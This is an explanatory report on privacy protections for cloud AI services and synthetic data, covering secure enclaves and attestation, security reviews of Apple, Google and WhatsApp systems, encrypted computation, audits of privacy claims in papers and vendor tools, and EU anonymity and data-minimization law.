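Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute both rely on secure hardware. Private AI Compute, Google's system, runs much of its software in enclaves, isolated areas of a processor that even the server's operating system cannot read. Before sending a request, the phone uses remote attestation to get evidence that the right software is running on genuine hardware. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the software and is tied to an encryption key. A server with altered software would produce a different statement, so it should not be able to decrypt the request.

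Users therefore must trust the chip's designer and the approved software, but not every employee with access to the data centre. They also depend on whoever checks the statement. In Apple's system, the phone checks it against a public log of approved software, which researchers can download and examine. In Google's 2025 version, the phone verified only that the server could use a certain key, and Google's internal systems decided which servers could use it.

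Google hired the security company NCC Group to review that version. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), NCC Group's Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposing user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". A single rogue administrator should not be able to read a request, but the company could authorize altered software that copies it. The reviewers considered some trust in Google unavoidable because it also designs the chips that process the readable data.

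In September 2026, Google published a tamper-proof record of the system's server software and the results of an independent audit, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users across devices*. Phones will be able to check that the software is authentic before sending personal data.

Secure hardware is fast enough for commercial use. Google says in its brief that its infrastructure can serve models at millions of queries per second. The brief includes no comparison of speeds with and without the protections, so it is unclear how much they slow the models down.

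### Computing on data that nobody can read

With encrypted computation, clients would not need to trust the server's hardware with a readable record. In multi-party computation, the client splits a record among several independent companies.

For example, suppose a simple risk score is twice a patient's age plus their blood pressure. A patient aged 36 with a blood pressure of 140 should get 212. The phone splits each value into two random-looking numbers, and everyone drops the thousands when adding:

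| | Company A | Company B | Sum without thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 700 | 336 | 36 |
| Blood pressure | 450 | 690 | 140 |
| Twice the age plus blood pressure | 850 | 362 | 212 |

Company A sees only 700 and 450, which could belong to any patient, and Company B learns just as little from its own numbers. Each company calculates its part of the score, and the phone adds the two results. The patient has to trust that the companies won't combine their numbers.

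Additions like these take little work. A neural network also has to compare and multiply hidden numbers, which in this approach usually requires the companies to exchange many more messages.

Fully homomorphic encryption needs only one company. The client encrypts the record, the server computes on the encrypted values without decrypting them, and only the client can decrypt the answer. The client doesn't have to trust the server to keep the record secret, although a faulty server could still return a wrong answer.

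Anderson and colleagues judged both techniques infeasible for modern AI. They wrote that homomorphic encryption is many orders of magnitude too slow. The techniques can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running an AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. These are expert estimates, not measurements. A slowdown of six orders of magnitude would turn a one-second wait for an answer into more than 11 days. A hospital's risk score with a few dozen inputs is much smaller than a language model, so the estimates do not rule out encrypted computation for it.

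### What outside testers found

A company's documents are good evidence of which privacy mechanisms it has chosen. Apple, for instance, would have little reason to build Private Cloud Compute if synthetic training data already protected live requests. The documents are much weaker evidence of how much privacy users get, because the software can contain mistakes even when the design is sound, and finding those mistakes requires outside testing.

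The review by Anderson and colleagues involved ten consultants and 100 days of work. The reviewers found that the timing of messages passing through the relay might reveal who had sent a request. They considered this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes it difficult to match a request to a person. The review did not cover the AMD processor platform the enclaves run on or the phone apps that send the requests. A flaw in either could expose a request even if everything the consultants examined worked correctly.

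A review of a similar system for WhatsApp found more serious problems. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found in 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. One of the eight was that remote attestation did not guarantee freshness. Without that guarantee, an attacker may be able to reuse an old statement about a server after its condition has changed. A low-severity issue was that the user's own device could record sensitive data related to a request. The two reviews had different scopes, so their results do not show which system is safer.

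Private Cloud Compute has had flaws too. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, states that an attacker with a privileged position in the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the problem in a later release. Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private Cloud Compute* (August 2026) reports that the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj received $150,000 for a flaw that let him divert data connected with AI requests to his own machine. His demonstration shows that the protection could fail, though it does not mean that criminals read users' requests.

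Synthetic training data would not have prevented such a leak, because the leaked data came from requests that a server was processing. Less detailed requests could have reduced the harm, but how much detail a user can leave out depends on the task. A user who wants help with the tone of a letter can remove the real names and addresses, but one who wants a summary of a doctor's email probably has to include the diagnosis. Removing details also doesn't hide what the timing or source of a request reveals.

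### When the service has to remember

Until 2026, Private AI Compute erased all context at the end of a task, so an intruder could not find old requests there. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory that persists across a user's devices. According to Pogorelec, Google will store this information encrypted, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When a model needs the information, an enclave will decrypt it, process the request, save any new context and encrypt everything again.

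The enclave is another place where an intruder could try to obtain personal data. Copying the archive would not be enough, because the intruder would also need a key from one of the user's devices, but breaking into the enclave at the right moment could bypass the encryption.

Synthetic records could replace a hospital's old queries, but not this archive, because an assistant must recall its owner's real appointments to be useful.

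Coarser records are possible in principle. Google describes something close to them, a short list of facts and preferences that an assistant can keep about each user instead of the full context, but says that such lists do not contain enough for continuous assistance. Google is promoting the alternative, however. To test its claim, researchers would have to give the same assistant both versions of the memory and measure how much worse its answers are with the shorter one.

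## Surveys of research papers, products and legal rules

Surveys of research papers and product documents show what evidence researchers and vendors offer when they call synthetic data private, whereas an attack experiment measures what a particular generator leaks. The law also matters because European data protection rules do not apply to data that count as anonymous.

### Privacy language in research papers

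In *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) examine how often researchers who use synthetic data and mention privacy also support the privacy claim. They searched 18,205 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICML, NeurIPS and ACL, three leading conferences on machine learning and language processing.

A program searched the full text of each paper for fixed phrases. It counted a paper as using synthetic data if it found an explicit phrase, such as "synthetic dataset" or "LLM-generated data", or a weaker one, such as "pseudo-labels", close to a word like "samples". Papers that only ran simulations did not count. The program then looked for four more groups of phrases:

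| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Privacy language | "GDPR", "confidential", "safe to share" |
| Formal privacy methods | "differential privacy", "epsilon", "Laplace" |
| Privacy attacks and audits | "membership inference", "canary" |
| Access controls | "secure enclave", "on-device" |

Zhao and colleagues classed a paper as relying on generation alone for privacy if it used synthetic data and contained privacy language but nothing from the last three groups.

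At all three conferences, a substantial share of the papers involving synthetic data mentioned privacy without any verification. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of such papers combined privacy language with a formal guarantee or an attack test. Nearly all such papers at NeurIPS contained privacy language, but Zhao and colleagues warn against reading much into this. The statements on ethics and reproducibility that NeurIPS requires account for most of that language, and an author who mentions personal data in such a statement has not necessarily claimed that synthetic data protect anyone.

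The researchers say they designed the search to undercount unsupported claims. It may well do so, because "epsilon" and "Laplace" are common in mathematics unrelated to privacy, and a paper that uses them can appear to offer a guarantee. However, the search could also overcount unsupported claims. One search term covers every word that begins with "anonym", so a note thanking the anonymous reviewers could count as privacy language. The program also cannot determine whether the privacy language refers to the synthetic data.

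Even a perfect search could not show how many of the datasets leak. A dataset published without evidence of privacy may still be harmless, for example because nobody's private records went into it. A dataset described as differentially private may come from faulty software, like the PrivBayes and PATE-GAN programs that Stadler and colleagues tested. Zhao and colleagues state that their audit describes how researchers talk about privacy and does not evaluate whether any method is safe.

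The conferences' instructions to authors do not specify what evidence a privacy claim needs. Zhao and colleagues propose a minimum standard for authors who present synthetic data as private. These authors should say which attacker and which kind of inference they have in mind, say which risks remain, and give at least one piece of evidence, such as a value of ε or the result of an attack. Authors who use synthetic data only to lower the risk would just need to say so.

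### What seven vendors offer

Zhao and colleagues also read the public documentation of seven commercial tools. Vendors of such tools routinely describe their output as "not personal data" or "anonymous by construction".

| Tool | Differential privacy | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tonic.ai | Optional, off by default | No external audit |
| Hazy, now part of SAS | Mentioned only | Internal risk scores |
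| YData | Optional, with adjustable ε | Internal tests, including attacks |
| Gretel | Optional | Internal privacy scores |
| Syntho | None | Outside review by SAS experts |
| MOSTLY AI | Unclear | Security certificates |
| DataCebo | Available, with adjustable ε | Included software that measures privacy loss |

Only DataCebo's tool received the rating "quantifiable DP". MOSTLY AI has SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates, which cover how a company handles data in general, but not whether its synthetic records reveal anything about the original ones.

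Some of the ratings do not match the researchers' notes. They rate Syntho's privacy guarantee as "audited". According to the notes, however, Syntho's documentation mentions no privacy audit, and the outside experts vouched for how well models work with the data. The researchers list differential privacy as optional for MOSTLY AI in one place and absent in another. They rate Tonic.ai as "no guarantees" even though customers can switch on differential privacy, which uses ε = 1 by default in some of its generators.

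Ganev and De Cristofaro report that about half of the leading vendors offer generators with differential privacy. Whatever their method, vendors commonly claim to meet the anonymization requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. These claims remain largely unverified, and there is no established standard for checking them. Ganev works for SAS, which sells synthetic data software.

Product documents are even weaker evidence about leakage than research papers. They describe what a customer can do with the software, but a customer may leave an optional protection off.

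### Synthetic data as a practical way to reduce risk

Many supporters of synthetic data make more modest claims than vendors do in their slogans. In *Toward Practical Anonymity*, a white paper from the engineering association IEEE, Boudewijn, Coyle and colleagues (2025) write that it is "almost certainly not accurate" to call data anonymous just because they are synthetic. They still consider synthetic data "inherently less risky than real data" and recommend them for practical reasons.

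Employees may wait weeks for permission to use their own company's records, and a business that wants to test a supplier's software may have to hand over confidential data first. With a synthetic copy, colleagues, developers and suppliers can start work without seeing a real record. An organization can also keep a synthetic version for long-term analysis after it has to delete the originals. Boudewijn and colleagues advise organizations to seek an acceptable balance of privacy and usefulness in each case, and they see no universal threshold for anonymity. They say their paper is not an IEEE standard, but they recommend that IEEE develop one.

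Zhao and colleagues describe two further arguments for relying on informal privacy checks. The first is that formal audits may be impractical in many workplaces. The second is that no privacy test is ever complete, so a failure to find copied records or identify anyone may be the best available evidence that the synthetic data are safer than the originals. Zhao and colleagues accept that synthetic data can reduce risk and that failed attacks are informative, but they object to treating this evidence as conclusive.

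The practical argument is convincing when the alternative is to share the real records, but two stronger claims are harder to defend. Boudewijn and colleagues write that synthetic data offer a "substantially more favorable" balance of privacy and usefulness than methods that mask or distort real data, but one of those methods, generalization, sometimes did better in direct comparisons. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, quoted by Ganev and De Cristofaro, has argued that synthesis makes any attack "virtually impossible" because the original observations are "simply no longer there". Successful membership inference attacks on synthetic data contradict this.

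### What experts accept as evidence

A synthetic row may match an original record by coincidence or because the generator memorized that patient's data, and a reader cannot tell which from the table alone.

Ganev and De Cristofaro therefore argue that anonymity claims should rest on assessing the generator and all the datasets it could produce, using the best known attacks. They conclude that differential privacy can make both the generator and its output anonymous if it is properly applied in a suitable context, but that similarity scores cannot.

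Their approach leaves open how much risk is acceptable. They do not specify how often an attack must succeed before data no longer counts as anonymous, and they note that experts have not agreed on a safe ε. Most deployments use values between 1 and 20. At ε = 20, one person's record may change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 485 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

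A panel of 13 technical experts was more sceptical about relying on ε (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025, *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*). The experts rated a list of statements anonymously. After each round, they saw how the group had voted and could change their ratings. Their answers became stable after three rounds, and they agreed on 10 of the 11 statements.

The panel agreed that similarity scores alone should not be used to measure privacy. It also agreed that ε does not adequately measure disclosure risk unless it is close to zero, so data from a differentially private generator need the same tests as any other synthetic data. The panel recommended testing all records instead of preselecting those thought to be vulnerable, because the selection may miss the people most at risk. Many attack experiments, including the one by Stadler and colleagues, preselect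 outliers.

The experts agreed on what to measure, but they remained uncertain about the only statement that proposed a numerical limit for an acceptable result, a membership inference score of 0.2, measured relative to guessing.

Pilgram and colleagues also question how researchers interpret membership inference. Papers often justify the test with the example of a dataset of HIV patients, where learning that someone is in the data reveals their diagnosis. But researchers usually pick the attacker's targets from the same population as the original records. In this example, all the targets would then have HIV, and the attacker would already know their diagnosis.

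In a simulation of Ottawa, the original data contained 1,000 of the city's 2,172 young people with HIV. If the attacker picks targets from those 2,172, a blind guess that someone is in the data is right 46% of the time. If the attacker picks from all 322,835 young people in the city, the same guess is right only 0.3% of the time, but a correct guess would reveal the diagnosis. The attack was also much less precise in the larger population. A hospital that wants to know whether its data could expose a diagnosis therefore needs a different test from the usual one.

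The consensus is the judgment of a small group of specialists, many of them recruited through one journal and one conference. The panel included no patient representatives because the organizers wanted a technical assessment.

### When a synthetic dataset is legally anonymous

Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person, regardless of how the organization produced them. In a 2014 opinion, the Article 29 Working Party offered two ways to check this, either by fully analyzing the identification risk or by testing the data against the three risks of singling out, linkability and inference.

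The EDPB (2024) addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, at the request of the Irish data protection authority. According to slides by the EDPB Secretariat (2025), a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, either directly or by querying the model. A generator is also a model trained on personal data, so a hospital that gives outsiders access to its generator should expect to meet this condition.

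In a later ruling, *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the same dataset can be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another. The EDPB applies this in its draft guidelines of July 2026. If a hospital sends patient data to an independent research institute, the data's status depends on whether the institute could identify the patients. If the recipient processes the data on the hospital's behalf, it depends on whether the hospital could identify them.

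The cloud company in the running example works on the hospital's behalf, so the second rule would apply to it. Removing a new patient's name from a record before sending it would not make the record anonymous for the cloud company, because the hospital still knows whose record it is.

The draft also mentions synthetic data. A synthetic dataset can fail the No Inference test if someone can query it with a few known facts about a person and infer something new. A dataset counts as anonymous only if everyone in it is protected, though not necessarily equally well. This condition is hard for generators to meet because they often expose people with unusual records. The EDPB adds that organizations should not call data "anonymous" if people are still identifiable, and that they need a legal basis for the anonymization itself because it involves processing personal data.

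The legal definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The member states opposed the amendment. Their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on the final text could not begin then because the European Parliament had not agreed its own position. The existing definition applies until the institutions adopt a reform.

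According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2024 Utah law classifies synthetic data as non-personal if they lack direct identifiers, without requiring any assessment of what an attacker could infer. People whose records went into a generator then have no right to access, correct or delete the synthetic data, even if those data reveal something about them. The same table could be exempt in Utah but count as personal data in the EU.

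### What a service may ask of a new client

Even if a hospital's synthetic table counts as anonymous everywhere, the hospital still has to justify the personal data it requests from the next patient. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the principle of data minimization, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, and it applies to each new record whatever data the hospital used for training. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* similarly explains, in its discussion of Opinion 28/2024, that the GDPR may stop applying to a model once a company has anonymized it, but still covers new personal data the company processes at deployment.

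The purpose of the hospital's service is to estimate the risk of a disease. If age bands gave equally good estimates, the hospital would find it hard to argue that it needs exact ages. It could hardly argue that its model accepts only exact ages, because the hospital chose that format. Experiments like those of Goldsteen and colleagues can show how many predictions would change with coarser data, but the article sets no threshold for how much accuracy an organization must give up.

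The hospital must also tell new patients who will receive their data. In *EDPS v SRB*, the court decided that this duty depends on whether the data are personal for the collector when it collects them. The hospital must therefore disclose a recipient even if that recipient could not identify anyone.

The surveys and expert reports contain little about the records that new clients submit. Zhao and colleagues searched for terms such as "on-device" and "secure enclave", which can refer to the protection of live requests, but not for terms about collecting less detailed data. Pilgram and colleagues' panel counted attribute disclosure only for people in the dataset. Ganev and De Cristofaro leave data minimization to future research. In its draft, the EDPB discusses a new loan applicant only to explain why the bank's old dataset can still be anonymous.

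Regulators have punished the collection of unnecessary data from applicants. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its handling of childcare benefits. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, tax offices had for several years processed data on whether Dutch applicants held a second nationality. They also used the data to combat organized fraud and to classify applicants automatically in a risk system.

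The authority found that none of these purposes required it. An applicant's right to live in the Netherlands could affect eligibility, but a Dutch citizen's second passport could not. The tax administration should have deleted the data by January 2014 but still held some in May 2018. DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) reports that the authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said citizens must be able to trust the government not to collect more personal information than the law allows.

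The risk system resembles the hospital's model because it processed applicants' records. Synthetic training data would not have resolved the authority's objection, because the tax offices would still have needed each applicant's real second nationality as long as the system used it as an input.

The case is a weaker precedent for exact ages. IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* reports that the data protection authority cited data minimization when it said that the tax administration should have deleted the data. But Enforcement Tracker's list of provisions for the fine includes Articles 5(1)(a) and 6(1)(e), which concern lawful processing, and not Article 5(1)(c), which covers data minimization. The authority also found that the administration had discriminated against applicants, whose second nationality was irrelevant to their claims. Age usually affects the risk of disease,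 so a dispute about the hospital's form would concern how precisely patients must state their age, which the Dutch authority did not have to decide.
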